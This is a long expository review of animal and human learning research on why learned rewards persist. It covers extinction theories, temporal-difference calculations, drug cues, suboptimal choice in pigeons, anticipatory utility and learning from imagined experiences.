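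*How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* sets out Abram Amsel's explanation, which is based on emotion. An animal that has often received a reward comes to expect it, and feels frustrated when it doesn't arrive. After a few such experiences, the animal begins to expect the frustration too, so it is both drawn towards the reward and put off. Under intermittent reward, an animal that carries on despite this conflict is sometimes rewarded, so it learns to keep going while it expects to be frustrated. It has already practised this when extinction begins, whereas an animal that has always been rewarded is frustrated for the first time and hasn't learned to keep going.

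John Capaldi explained persistence by memory instead of emotion. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, his sequential theory says that animals learn to associate runs of unrewarded responses with the reward that eventually follows. A rat that has often been fed after three or four unrewarded responses will treat the memory of them as a sign that food is coming. During extinction, unrewarded responses accumulate, giving the rat more and more of the signal that prompts it to respond. On this theory, persistence should depend on the length of the unrewarded runs before each reward as well as the overall percentage of responses rewarded.

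Other researchers argue that the effect depends on how hard it is to tell extinction from training. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a version in which animals count expected rewards that failed to arrive. If a rat gives up after missing ten of them, it will respond 10 times if food used to come on every trial and 100 times if food came on a tenth of trials. Calculating the odds of a run of misses gives a similar result. After training with food on half the trials, five misses in a row are already unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 32. With food on a tenth of trials, it takes 29 misses in a row for the chance to drop below 1 in 20. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* notes that Redish and colleagues reproduced the effect in a reinforcement-learning program that used the time since the last reward to infer whether conditions had changed.

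*Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* gives learned reward a direct role. It argues that a cue present on every trial triggers dopamine on every trial, so the brain gets continuous reinforcement even when food is intermittent. This could help to explain how animals learn at all when reward is patchy. It explains less convincingly why they persist longer after reward stops, because the dopamine response to a cue is smaller when reward is less likely, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* acknowledges. A cue for a 50% chance of food therefore starts extinction with a smaller dopamine response than a cue for certain food.

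The paper predicts that children with ADHD will give up sooner after intermittent reward, because it supposes that their dopamine response to cues is weak. Amsel predicted the same, but because he thought these children did not learn to tolerate frustration. If they do give up sooner, we would therefore still not know which explanation is right.

Amsel's and Capaldi's theories both complicate the dispute about grounding, because under either one an animal may persist without reward even if it has found nothing else rewarding. Real rewards may have taught it a habit of persisting, and under both theories that habit should weaken once the rewards have been gone long enough.

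### Second-order schedules

Learned rewards can sustain a lot of behaviour between primary ones. *The amygdala* defines a second-order schedule as one in which a certain number of responses produces a brief cue, and a certain number of cues, or responses over a certain period, produces the primary reward. For example, if every tenth press turns on a light for a second and every tenth light comes with an infusion of cocaine, a rat makes 100 presses for each infusion but never more than ten without a light. To test whether the lights matter, an experimenter can leave them out and keep the drug on the same schedule. If the rat presses less, the lights were sustaining some of the pressing.

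The temporal-difference rule explains why a cue in such a chain can be worth far more than its own chance of a reward. Assume that the rat can't count lights, so that each one seems to have a one-in-ten chance of bringing the drug, and that otherwise it leads to another light. Count the drug as worth 1, end the calculation when it arrives, and ignore the effort of pressing. Then

V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × γ × V

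With γ at 0.95, V is about 0.69, since a miss still leads to another chance. In the earlier example, a light with a 5% chance of food was worth only 0.05 because nothing of value followed a miss.

If the experimenter takes the drug away but leaves the lights, every light leads only to another light, and the equation becomes V = 0.95 × V, which is true only if V is zero. The lights therefore lose their value eventually, but slowly, because each one is still followed by another that is almost as valuable. The prediction error is only 5% of the current value, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the rat corrects a tenth of that error, so the value falls by 0.5% per light. It takes about 460 lights, or 4,600 presses, to fall to a tenth of where it started, compared with 22 trials for the single light with nothing after it.

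This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and a real rat might well notice that the drug has gone. It does show that a long chain of learned rewards can far outlast its primary reward under the ordinary rule alone. But nothing in the rule suggests that a chain could run for ever on its own.

### Cues for drugs

Drug cues are the usual example of learned rewards that persist. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) had rats poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, and a visual cue accompanied each infusion. The rats could later press a lever that produced only the cue. They pressed this lever more than an inactive one after 24 sessions with cocaine, but not after 3, so even a powerful drug needed repeated pairings to make its cue rewarding.

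Cues linked to a drug can keep motivating behaviour after the drug stops. Milton and Everitt, citing Di Ciano and Everitt (2004), call the memories behind drug-seeking "remarkably persistent" and use this to explain why addicts remain at risk of relapse long after they quit. Rats' lever-pressing for cocaine cues can even increase over the first months without the drug, which researchers call the incubation of craving.

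But an abstinent rat in its home cage doesn't encounter the cue. The temporal-difference rule already predicts that a cue will keep its value through months of absence, though it doesn't predict an increase. To count against the idea that a learned reward needs upkeep, an experiment has to show that the cue keeps its value after being presented repeatedly without the drug.

Friedbert Weiss and colleagues came closer to this with a white noise that signalled when a reward was available. While the noise was on, rats pressed for sweetened condensed milk about 80 times per session. The researchers then extinguished the pressing by withholding both the noise and the milk, and brought the noise back. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the noise did not restart the pressing, immediately or three months later. A noise that had signalled cocaine did restart it, even after months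 of abstinence.

This suggests that how long a learned reward keeps working depends on the primary reward it was paired with, and that drugs are a poor guide to ordinary learned rewards. However, the rats did not have to work for the noise, so the experiment measured how strongly the noise prompted pressing, not how well it rewarded pressing. Rats might still have pressed a lever to hear a noise that had been paired with sweet milk.

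### Cues that outlive the value of the food

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), rats pressed a lever for a cue linked to sugar water even after sickness had put them off the sugar water. This is evidence against the idea that a cue works only as a token for food. The rats had never pressed a lever for the cue before they were put off the sugar water, so the pressing was a new response rather than an old habit.

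In 2007, Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the test with 11 rats (*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*). For two to three weeks, a cue came before flavoured sugar pellets. The experimenters then let about half the rats eat the pellets in their home cages and injected them straight afterwards with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other rats got the same pellets and injections, but on separate days from each other. After two or three sessions, the first group had stopped eating the pellets. The experimenters then removed the food cup from the training box and gave the rats two new responses, one of which produced the cue for a second at a time. Both groups responded more for this cue than for a control cue, and the first group's aversion to the pellets made no significant difference.

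The preference for the cue was only just statistically significant, and with so few rats the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of value. The rats had also become ill in their home cages, so perhaps they did not expect the pellets to be bad in the training box. This second concern is less serious because Holland found that, even after long training, rats' ordinary responses to a food signal fell when he paired the food with a toxin. Rats can therefore apply what they have learned about spoiled food when the signal appears.

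The same cue can evidently affect behaviour in more than one way. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) distinguishes rats that approach the cue itself from rats that go to where the food will arrive. Spoiling the food reduced visits to the food site but not approaches to the cue.

Burke and colleagues also showed that a cue can reinforce behaviour by bringing a particular food to mind. They used two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally, say banana and grape, and trained the rats with one light that predicted banana and another that predicted grape. They then presented the grape light together with a new sound, and gave the rats banana. Because the rats already expected something equally good, the sound signalled only which flavour was coming, not how good the pellets would be. Five rats worked for the sound as much as for a normally trained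 cue.

So the token account correctly describes one thing that cues do, but it is not a complete theory. The reviewers of *Preconditioned cues have no value* disagreed about whether working for a cue is a good test of the cue's stored value. If knowing which food is coming can be enough to make a rat press, pressing alone does not prove that the cue has any value of its own, so the devaluation test is also needed.

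These results don't refute upkeep. Spoiling the food changed what the rats would get after the cue, but they had not yet experienced the cue followed by nothing or by something bad. Under the temporal-difference rule, the cue's stored value does not change until they do. Parkinson's experiment shows that a learned reward can be independent of its primary reward's current value. Extinction trials are needed to test whether it could survive without any primary reward.

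### Slow decay or no decay?

Extinction is more complicated than the falling curve of the temporal-difference rule. *The amygdala* explains that an animal keeps the original association but forms a second memory, that the cue now brings nothing, which suppresses the first in the place where the second was learned. Rigoli describes responses that return when the cue appears in a different chamber or after some time has passed. He adds that nobody has established whether learned rewards recover in the same way. If they do, a cue that no longer motivates a rat in one box could still have most of its value elsewhere, and counting presses in that box would overstate the loss.

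A cue may also keep its value after the cue that gave it that value has undergone extinction. In 1972, Rizley and Rescorla trained rats to fear one cue by following it with a shock, and then to fear a second cue by following it with the first. They then presented the first cue without the shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second. This result concerns fear, and the second cue had not itself gone through extinction. Even so, it counts against the idea that a learned value disappears as soon as its source loses value.

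Rigoli mentions that people mostly acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults, and takes this as a hint that acquired incentives may resist change. The hint is weak because the rewards have not stopped, since honest people still receive trust and approval for being honest. A better test would be whether someone stays honest after moving to a place where honesty brings only trouble.

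It is hard to show that a learned reward never decays, because slow decay looks like no decay for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the light would still have a tenth of its value after about 230 trials without food. The light would also gain value that slowly, unless animals learn less from outcomes that are worse than expected than from those that are better. To rule out slow decay, an experimenter would have to present a cue thousands of times without its primary reward, in the same surroundings, and find that the animal worked as hard for it at the end as at the beginning. The work would also have to bring the animal no other reward, such as a runway to explore. Zimmerman's rats came closest to this, but the 1959 procedure didn't meet the last condition because it gave them a runway.

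The evidence therefore favours slow decay. Cues such as buzzers and lights seem to need some continued pairing with a primary reward, but this requirement is much weaker than it sounds. A reward on one trial in ten, a long chain of cues or a change of surroundings can each keep a learned reward working long after a simple average of its results would have made it worthless.

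## Why do animals and people work for signals of rewards that seldom come?

In extinction experiments the food has stopped. Pigeons will also give up food that is still available, in return for an early signal of whether food is coming. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* calls the usual test of this the "suboptimal choice task". In the best-known version, from 2010, the psychologists Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall gave eight hungry pigeons repeated choices between two keys:

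- Pecking the signalled key turned on one colour on 20% of trials, and food always followed ten seconds later. On the other 80% it turned on a different colour, and food never followed.
- Pecking the unsignalled key also turned on one of two colours, but food followed each of them only half the time.

The expected amounts of food per choice were

signalled key: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

unsignalled key: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

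A hundred choices of the signalled key would yield about 20 meals, and a hundred of the other key about 50. By the twelfth session, the pigeons chose the signalled key 97% of the time.

The pigeons' preference for the poorer option depended on the signals, and they had not simply failed to notice that it gave less food. In the last stage of the experiment, Stagner and Zentall changed the colours on the poorer option so that both meant a 20% chance of food. Each option gave the same amount of food overall as before, but the pigeons now chose the poorer one only 12% of the time.

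Other versions give similar results. In an experiment that *Macphail (1987) Revisited* presents as a closer match to gambling, pigeons chose between three pellets for certain and a 20% chance of a ten-pellet "jackpot", which averages two pellets. They preferred the gamble when a light announced the result. Pigeons in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* earned just over half as much food when signals announced the outcomes as they did without signals. *When Good News Leads to Bad Choices* reports that Kendall showed in 1974 that pigeons would sometimes choose food half the time over food every time.

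The temporal-difference rule predicts none of this. It gives the good colour a value of 1 and the bad colour a value of 0, then weights each by how often it appears, so the signalled key is worth 0.2. The good colour may well be a learned reward, but something must give it more weight than the rule does.

### Good news, information or a foraging rule

*Inhibition and paradoxical choice* points out that most explanations assume the pigeon ignores the bad colour. For this to explain the choice, the pigeon must leave that colour out of the average altogether, rather than count it as zero as the rule already does. It then judges the signalled key by its good colour alone, and the comparison is 1 against 0.5 in that key's favour. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* supports this reading with evidence that a signal's value predicts pigeons' choices better than its frequency does.

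Stagner and Zentall suggested that the good colour is attractive because it signals much more food than the pigeon expected. After pecking the signalled key, the pigeon expects 0.2 of a meal. The good colour raises that by 0.8 and the bad colour lowers it by 0.2. But the bad colour is four times as common, so the average gain (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) equals the average loss (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Their explanation therefore works only if good surprises affect the pigeon more than bad ones.

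Even that isn't enough, because the unsignalled key also produces surprises, when the food does or doesn't arrive. Each is a gain or loss of 0.5, and half are gains, so the average gain is 0.25, which is larger than the signalled key's 0.16. An explanation based on surprise therefore needs a reason why good news is worth more when the pigeon still has ten seconds to wait.

*Suboptimal choice* (Dunn, Pisklak and colleagues, 2023) reviews and quantifies the "signal for good news" model, in which a signal for food becomes especially rewarding when food would otherwise be uncertain. Uncertainty matters in this model only because it makes the signal more rewarding.

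Another explanation is that animals value information for its own sake, but an experiment with pigeons fits a taste for good news much better. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Uncertainty is highest at a 50% chance, which carries one bit, while chances of 12.5% and 87.5% each carry 0.54 bits. A signal that reveals the outcome therefore gives the same information at either of those two chances. Roper and Zentall tested pigeons at both in 1999, with equal food on the two options. The birds chose the signals 98% of the time when food was rare and 68% when it was common. However, a later experiment by González and colleagues found that pigeons' preference rose with uncertainty, according to *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024).

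Bad news also tests whether animals work for information, because it removes as much uncertainty as good news does. An animal that wanted information should work for a signal that only announces the absence of food. *Optimal and Non-optimal Behavior Across Species* (Fantino) concluded that animals prefer no news to bad news. *Good news is better than bad news* (Sears, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) found that for pigeons bad news was no worse than no news. These results disagree about whether bad news is unpleasant, but in neither case did the animals seek it out.

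Rats may be different. Ajuwon and colleagues describe rats that preferred the informative option even when it obviously signalled only the absence of food. This is evidence that the rats valued information, but not proof. If a tone always means no food, silence means food, so the silence itself could have become a learned reward.

The third explanation is that the pigeons are following a rule that works well outside the laboratory. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied starlings, argued that a wild bird that sees a bad sign can leave and look elsewhere. A laboratory bird can't leave, but on this account it chooses as if it could. If leaving took no time, a hundred choices of the signalled key would involve only 20 waits of ten seconds, and the bird would get a meal for every 10 seconds of waiting. With the unsignalled key it would have to sit through all 100 waits for 50 meals, which is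 20 seconds per meal, or twice as long.

On the foraging account, the signal guides the search for food and need not be rewarding in itself. This account fits rats less well, because they stop preferring the informative option when it loses them a lot of food, whereas pigeons and starlings keep preferring it even when it brings a fifth as much. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the explanations could all be partly right. Of the three, the idea that good news is a learned reward seems to me to have the strongest evidence in birds, but only in the sense that it explains the most tests. The foraging account explains why evolution might have left birds with such a bias.

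### Monkeys that chose to know sooner

Misjudged odds could explain part of the pigeons' behaviour, since a bird that neglects how often the good colour appears in effect overestimates its chances. This explanation is less likely when both options lead to the same rewards. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two thirsty macaques such a choice. On each trial the monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and got either a big or a small drink of water a few seconds later. A shape appeared after either choice, but it showed which drink was coming only if the monkey had chosen one particular colour.

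For one of the monkeys, a big drink was 0.88 ml and a small one 0.04 ml. Both were equally likely whichever target it chose, so it could expect an average of 0.46 ml either way. The temporal-difference rule therefore predicts no preference. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

In a second task, both monkeys still chose to find out the size of the drink early, even though they would have had time to get ready to drink without doing so. A shape that always revealed the size appeared for the last 1.5 seconds, whatever the monkey had chosen. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

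The team also recorded from 47 probable dopamine neurons, selected because they responded to the value of water. These neurons typically fired more when the informative target appeared and less when only the uninformative one was available. In the monkey whose preference varied from day to day, this difference was larger on days when the preference was stronger. The neurons' responses to water itself showed no such relationship.

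So the dopamine system responds to the prospect of information much as it responds to the prospect of water. But this doesn't show that information is a primary reward. The informative target led half the time to a shape that had always come before a big drink, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that this shape might have added more value than the shape for a small drink took away. A better test would offer information about something that had never involved food or drink. Ajuwon and colleagues recommend such experiments, and think macaques provide the best evidence so far of humanlike curiosity in another species.

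### The pleasure of waiting

Another explanation, from economics, is that waiting for something good can be pleasant. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread a person feels now about a later event. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice after various delays. On average they would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid one now. The questions were hypothetical and the group was small, but both results are the opposite of what ordinary discounting predicts, which is that a delay always makes an event matter less.

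In Loewenstein's model, the anticipation that a person feels at time t, before an event that starts at time T, is

A(t) = (α/δ) × U × e^(−δ(T − t)) × (1 − e^(−δL))

- U is the pleasure per unit of time during the event, and L is how long the event lasts.
- α (alpha) is how vividly the person can imagine the event.
- δ (delta) is how sharply anticipation is concentrated in the time just before the event. A person with a low δ savours things that are far off.

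The value of the event today is the pleasure of the event plus all the anticipation before it, both discounted at an ordinary rate r. For a very brief event with a total pleasure of 1, this simplifies to

value today = e^(−rT) + α × [e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)] / (δ − r)

Suppose r is 0.1 per day, δ is 0.5 and α is 0.4. An immediate kiss is worth 1. A kiss in three days is worth 1.26, with 0.74 from the kiss and 0.52 from the anticipation. A kiss in ten days is worth 0.73, because discounting outweighs the value of anticipation. The best delay is about 2.3 days. In this simplified version, a short delay increases the total value whenever α is greater than r, which is more likely for vivid events.

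Anticipation is a reward that comes before the event. This matters for the dispute about grounding because a person could get this reward many times from events that never happened, as long as they kept expecting them. Loewenstein's model doesn't cover that case, since it assumes the event is certain.

### Why surprise might amplify anticipation

Anticipation alone can't explain why the monkeys wanted early information. If anticipation is proportional to the chance of a reward, two trials spent at 50% produce as much of it as one trial at 100% and one at zero. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, proposed that a prediction error amplifies the anticipation that follows it:

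weight on anticipation = η₀ + c × |prediction error|

Here η₀ (eta) is the ordinary weight and c is the strength of the amplification. The vertical bars mean that the size of the error matters but not its direction, so bad news can amplify dread too.

This would explain why surprise is worth more at the signal than at the food. After the food arrives, there is nothing left to anticipate. Take Stagner and Zentall's keys, with food worth 1, η₀ = 1 and c = 5, and for simplicity ignore discounting and calculate the error from food alone. The good colour produces an error of 0.8, so the weight is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. If the wait is long enough for unamplified anticipation to be worth 1, then

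signalled key: 0.2 × (1 + 5 × 1) = 1.2

unsignalled key: 0.5 × (1 + 1 × 1) = 1.0

If the wait is so short that unamplified anticipation is worth only 0.1, the values are 0.3 and 0.55, and the pigeon should choose the key with more food. Pigeons do prefer the signalled option more strongly when the delay is longer. In an experiment by Spetch and colleagues, some also pecked enthusiastically after a signal that food was coming, but were fairly quiet while waiting for food that had always been certain.

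Iigaya and colleagues tested the effect of delay in people, using erotic pictures as the reward because people can enjoy a picture immediately but can't spend money during an experiment. Fourteen heterosexual men chose whether to find out in advance if a picture was coming. The chance was always 50%. They showed no preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but clearly preferred to find out in advance when the wait was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment, with 31 participants and delays in random order, showed the same pattern.

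These results fit amplified anticipation, but they also fit the simpler idea that uncertainty is unpleasant, so people should want to escape it more when it would last longer. The team did not compare their model with one based on this idea. Neither experiment asked people to give up any pictures in return for knowing, so neither shows people accepting less reward, as the pigeons did. The model also fit the human data only when "no picture" had a negative value, whereas a value of zero had been enough for the pigeon data.

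In Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *The value of what’s to come*, 39 people did a similar task in a brain scanner. Their preference for knowing again grew with the delay, but did not vary consistently with the probability of a picture. Three regions matched different parts of the model:

- Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, followed the predicted course of anticipation during the wait.
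- Activity in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons are, matched the prediction error when the news arrived.
- The hippocampus, which helps people remember and imagine events, responded to surprise and stayed more active after good news.

The team found no significant match in the ventral striatum, a region that often responds to prediction errors, and suggested that the long delays might explain this. The scans make the model more plausible because they show the kind of signals it requires, but they don't show that those signals felt pleasant or caused anyone's choices.

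### Wanting the signal without liking it

Experiments with pigeons suggest that an animal may be drawn to a signal without enjoying it. Sign-tracking means approaching the signal for a reward instead of the place where the reward will arrive. In a 1970s experiment, Hearst and Jenkins put pigeons in a long box with a light at some distance from the food tray. When the light came on, the pigeons ran to peck it and often got back too late to eat, although pecking had no effect on whether the food came. In 1969, Williams and Williams had cancelled the food whenever a pigeon pecked the light, but many of the birds kept pecking.

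Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, whose theory of addiction separates "wanting" from "liking", explain sign-tracking in the same way. They found that rats with almost no dopamine still liked sugar, and licked their lips when it was put in their mouths, but no longer wanted food. The rats would not seek it and would starve without help.

Wanting can also change faster than the temporal-difference rule allows. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever preceded a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, though they had never tasted salt in that state. The lever had never preceded anything good, so its attraction can't have been an average of past rewards. It still depended on a bodily need, which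 is some support for grounding.

In the suboptimal choice task, this theory implies that the good colour draws the pigeon to the poorer key even if the pigeon doesn't enjoy the wait. On Iigaya's account, the wait is valuable, and an observer can't tell from the pecking alone which is right. People can report their feelings, so gambling is useful to study.

### Near misses and lottery tickets

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. In 2009 Luke Clark and colleagues had volunteers play a simple slot machine and rate each result. The volunteers found near misses less pleasant than complete misses, but near misses made them want to play more, at least when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. When volunteers played in a brain scanner, near misses also activated some of the brain areas that responded to wins.

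This looks like wanting without liking, and the near miss could be a learned reward because it resembles a win. Misjudged odds explain it just as well. In darts, a near miss is a sign that the player is getting better, and someone who treats a slot machine like darts will expect to win soon. The effect depended on choosing the symbol, which favours this second explanation because choosing gives a false sense of control. The effect on actual play is also doubtful. In 2020 Pisklak, Yong and Spetch found that near misses did not keep pigeons or people responding for longer than other losses did.

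There is also little evidence that people choose as the pigeons do. *Human and pigeon suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Diller and Pietrzykowski, 2019) noted that researchers often compared the task to gambling but had little data to support the comparison. In some later experiments, people chose almost entirely by the probability of a payoff and showed no preference for early information.

A lottery also differs from the task in that most of the waiting comes before the draw, when a jackpot is extremely unlikely. The pigeon waits after seeing the good colour, when food is certain. The lottery player has had no good news to amplify anticipation, so the pleasure must come from the ticket itself.

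Some direct evidence of such pleasure comes from a field experiment with the Dutch State Lottery, published in 2020. Martijn Burger and colleagues found that taking part made people happier before the draw, while winning a small prize made no difference to their happiness. Anticipatory utility predicts this pleasure before the draw, and the pleasure would reward almost every ticket purchase, however rarely tickets won.

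The results of draws are a less promising source of pleasure. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes work by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's happiness during a gambling task rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones. For a player who knows the odds, those errors average out to zero, because the many small disappointments cancel the rare large surprise. The results therefore can't make the lottery enjoyable overall unless good surprises affect happiness more than disappointments of the same size.

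Anticipation can easily make up for the poor odds. If a $2 ticket returns $1 on average, the player needs only a dollar's worth of pleasure from the wait to break even. But if anticipation increased the value of all future money, putting the $2 in a savings account would be even better. Loewenstein's students showed no sign of savouring a gain of $4. The explanation works only if a jackpot is much more vivid than savings, or if people's anticipation hardly depends on the odds. The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes further and argues that gamblers use bets to support rewards they generate mentally.

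People may be happy to hold a lottery ticket before the draw because they greatly overestimate their chance of winning. Researchers could test this by teaching players the true odds, checking that they believed them, and seeing whether they still bought tickets and enjoyed holding them. If they did both, the ticket would be rewarding for some reason other than a mistaken expectation of money.

Even then, a player might keep buying to avoid regret. In the Dutch Postcode Lottery a person's postcode serves as the ticket number, so people who don't play can find out that they would have won. Zeelenberg and Pieters reported in 2004 that the prospect of this regret influenced decisions to play the postcode lottery but not an ordinary lottery. The Ohio man who played the same numbers for 22 years could have faced a similar regret, because he would have recognised his numbers if they had come up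 in a week he skipped.

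## Can imagining a reward change what someone values and does?

A lottery player can imagine winning as often as he likes, whatever happens in the draw. If he learns from imagined wins much as he would from real ones, a ticket could keep its value for years without paying out. The temporal-difference rule allows for this, because its reward signal need not come from an outside event. For an imagined meeting with an acquaintance, with nothing of value to follow, the rule becomes

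V(person) ← V(person) + α[r(imagined) − V(person)]

where r(imagined) is how good the imagined meeting feels. Suppose a man values a colleague at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). He imagines her bringing him a birthday cake, and the scene feels like a 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so with α at 0.1 her value rises to 0.55, though she has done nothing.

People can surprise themselves with an imagined scene because the brain draws on different knowledge for the scene and the expectation. His expectation is a stored estimate that summarises his past dealings with the colleague. The scene comes from his world model, a learned model of how his surroundings behave, which he can use to imagine outcomes (some AI agents train on imagined outcomes too). He can combine what he knows about her with what he knows about birthdays, and the result may feel better than the stored estimate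 implied. If he keeps imagining the same cake, the value he assigns her approaches 1 and the error approaches zero. Under this rule, repeating a pleasant scene should have less and less effect, but it should never make him value her less.

### Choosing whom to imagine

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues tested this idea in a brain scanner in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025). They recruited 50 people and excluded one who fell asleep. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated only the last 30, because people tend to list their favourites first. The team picked six people the participant felt roughly neutral about. Two became "high-reward" people, two became "low-reward" people, and two served as a baseline and never appeared in the task.

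Each of the 96 trials had three steps:

- The participant saw the names of one high-reward and one low-reward person, and chose the one they expected to imagine in a more pleasant event.
- A sentence then described a scenario with the chosen person, and the participant imagined it for eight seconds. In a pleasant scenario the person might wish them a happy birthday, and in an unpleasant one return their bike broken.
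- The participant rated how pleasant the imagined event had been.

High-reward people appeared in pleasant scenarios 80% of the time and low-reward people 30% of the time. Participants had to discover this by choosing. All 49 apparently chose the high-reward people more than half the time, since the reported test statistic is the largest possible for a group of that size. Afterwards, their liking for the high-reward people had increased relative to the baseline pair, while their liking for the low-reward people had not changed. Participants with a stronger preference in the task tended to show a larger increase in liking (correlation of 0.40).

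The team compared five explanations of the choices. The Rescorla–Wagner rule started each person's value at 0.5 and counted a pleasant rating as 1 and an unpleasant one as 0, so the values should drift towards about 0.8 and 0.3. The other four explanations were random choice, repeating earlier choices out of habit, staying with a person after a good scene and switching after a bad one, and a mixture of value learning and habit. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the Rescorla–Wagner rule did best for 32 participants, habit for 11 and the mixture for 6. The mixture necessarily matched the choices more closely because it includes the simpler rule, but not by enough to justify its extra parameters. Habit may therefore have played some part.

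During the eight seconds of imagining, activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with the prediction error calculated from the rule. Sustained activity over the whole period fitted the scans better than a brief response to the sentence. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people think about others, activity patterns differed between acquaintances. Activity there also rose with the value of the chosen person, and the region's link with the striatum was stronger when the prediction error was larger. The scans measured blood oxygen, so they don't show directly that dopamine carried the error.

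### What the experiment leaves open

Some of the surprise in this task came from outside the imagination, because participants could not know which sentence would appear. They may have just learned which names came with nice sentences, and someone who never imagined anything could have made the same choices by keeping a rough count. The sustained striatal activity is evidence against this explanation, as is a measure of vividness that the team calculated from the scans. By that measure, participants did imagine the scenes, and the scenes with high-reward people that they imagined more vividly also felt more strongly pleasant or unpleasant. Daydreamers, however, also choose what to imagine, so an experiment in which people made up their own scenarios would test whether they can still surprise themselves.

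The change in liking is better evidence than the choices, because nobody asked participants to rate people by how pleasant their sentences had been. But participants gave the second rating in the same session, and the team reports no follow-up a week later and no observation of how participants treated the acquaintances when they next met.

So the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts when the imagined reward never arrives. Suppose a lottery player imagines six wins, each worth 1, for every draw that pays nothing. If imagined and real results have equal effects on the ticket's value, that value settles at 6/7, or about 0.86. If each imagined win has only a hundredth of the effect of a real result, the value settles at about 0.06. Daydreams alone could keep the ticket attractive under the first weighting but would hardly matter under the second. Dabas and colleagues did not measure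 the relative weight, since their task contained no real outcomes. The same participants did an ordinary reward-learning task for another project, so it may be possible to compare learning rates. That comparison would not show what happens when imagined and real results conflict.

The experiment also does not show that imagining bad events makes people value someone less. Participants did not come to dislike the low-reward people, although the senior researcher, Roland Benoit, said in CU Boulder's press release *Your brain on imagination* that "you can paint the world black just by imagining it". The team suggests that the scenes with these people were less vivid and often neutral, and that repeatedly thinking about someone may increase liking whatever the scene. Participants also imagined the low-reward people less often as they learned to avoid choosing them. People can probably still learn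 from imagining bad events, since Dabas and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which unpleasant mental imagery created a new conditioned fear.

In the dispute about grounding, the experiment is better evidence about what sustains a reward's value than about where that value comes from. Participants came to value people more without receiving anything from them. But an imagined birthday greeting presumably felt pleasant because of real birthdays, or because people have a built-in taste for approval, so its value may still have come from a primary reward.

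### Imagined meetings in neutral places

An earlier experiment showed that imagination can transfer value from one thing to another. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked participants to name places and people they knew, including people they strongly disliked. For each participant, the team chose 28 places the participant felt neutral about and paired half with the people they liked most and half with people they disliked. The participant then imagined meeting each person at the paired place three times.

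Afterwards participants liked all the places more, but their liking had grown most for the places where they had imagined people they liked. The team analysed 18 participants in the first experiment, after excluding 12 who had moved too much or fallen asleep in the scanner. A preregistered repeat with 30 participants gave the same result. The difference between the two kinds of place was 0.87 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second. In the first, the liked people were also more familiar, which might have caused the difference, but the second experiment matched the two groups of imagined people on familiarity.

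The neutral places gained value even though the participant and the friend never met there. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during the imagined meetings predicted how much a participant's liking for the place would rise. Benoit and colleagues suggest that this activity might reflect a prediction error, an idea that Dabas and colleagues later tested.

The increase for places paired with disliked people is harder to interpret. Benoit and colleagues had no baseline, such as neutral people in neutral places, so they could not separate the effect of the person from the effect of thinking about a place several times. The experiment therefore supports the claim that imagining good and bad company affects a place's appeal differently, but not the stronger claim that imagining bad company makes a place less attractive.

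### Rats that learn about absent food

*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes how the psychologist Peter Holland used rats to test whether an animal can learn about a food that isn't there. The rats first learned that a tone signalled sucrose. Holland then paired the tone with illness, without giving them any sucrose. When the rats later had access to sucrose, they consumed less of it, although they had never been ill after having it.

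Holland proposed that the tone reminded the rats of the taste of sucrose, and that they associated that taste with being ill. This is now called mediated learning, and some physical evidence supports it. *Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1* cites experiments in which a tone or smell that had signalled sugar activated neurons in rats' gustatory cortex, the part of the brain that processes taste, so the cue evidently did more than signal that something good was coming.

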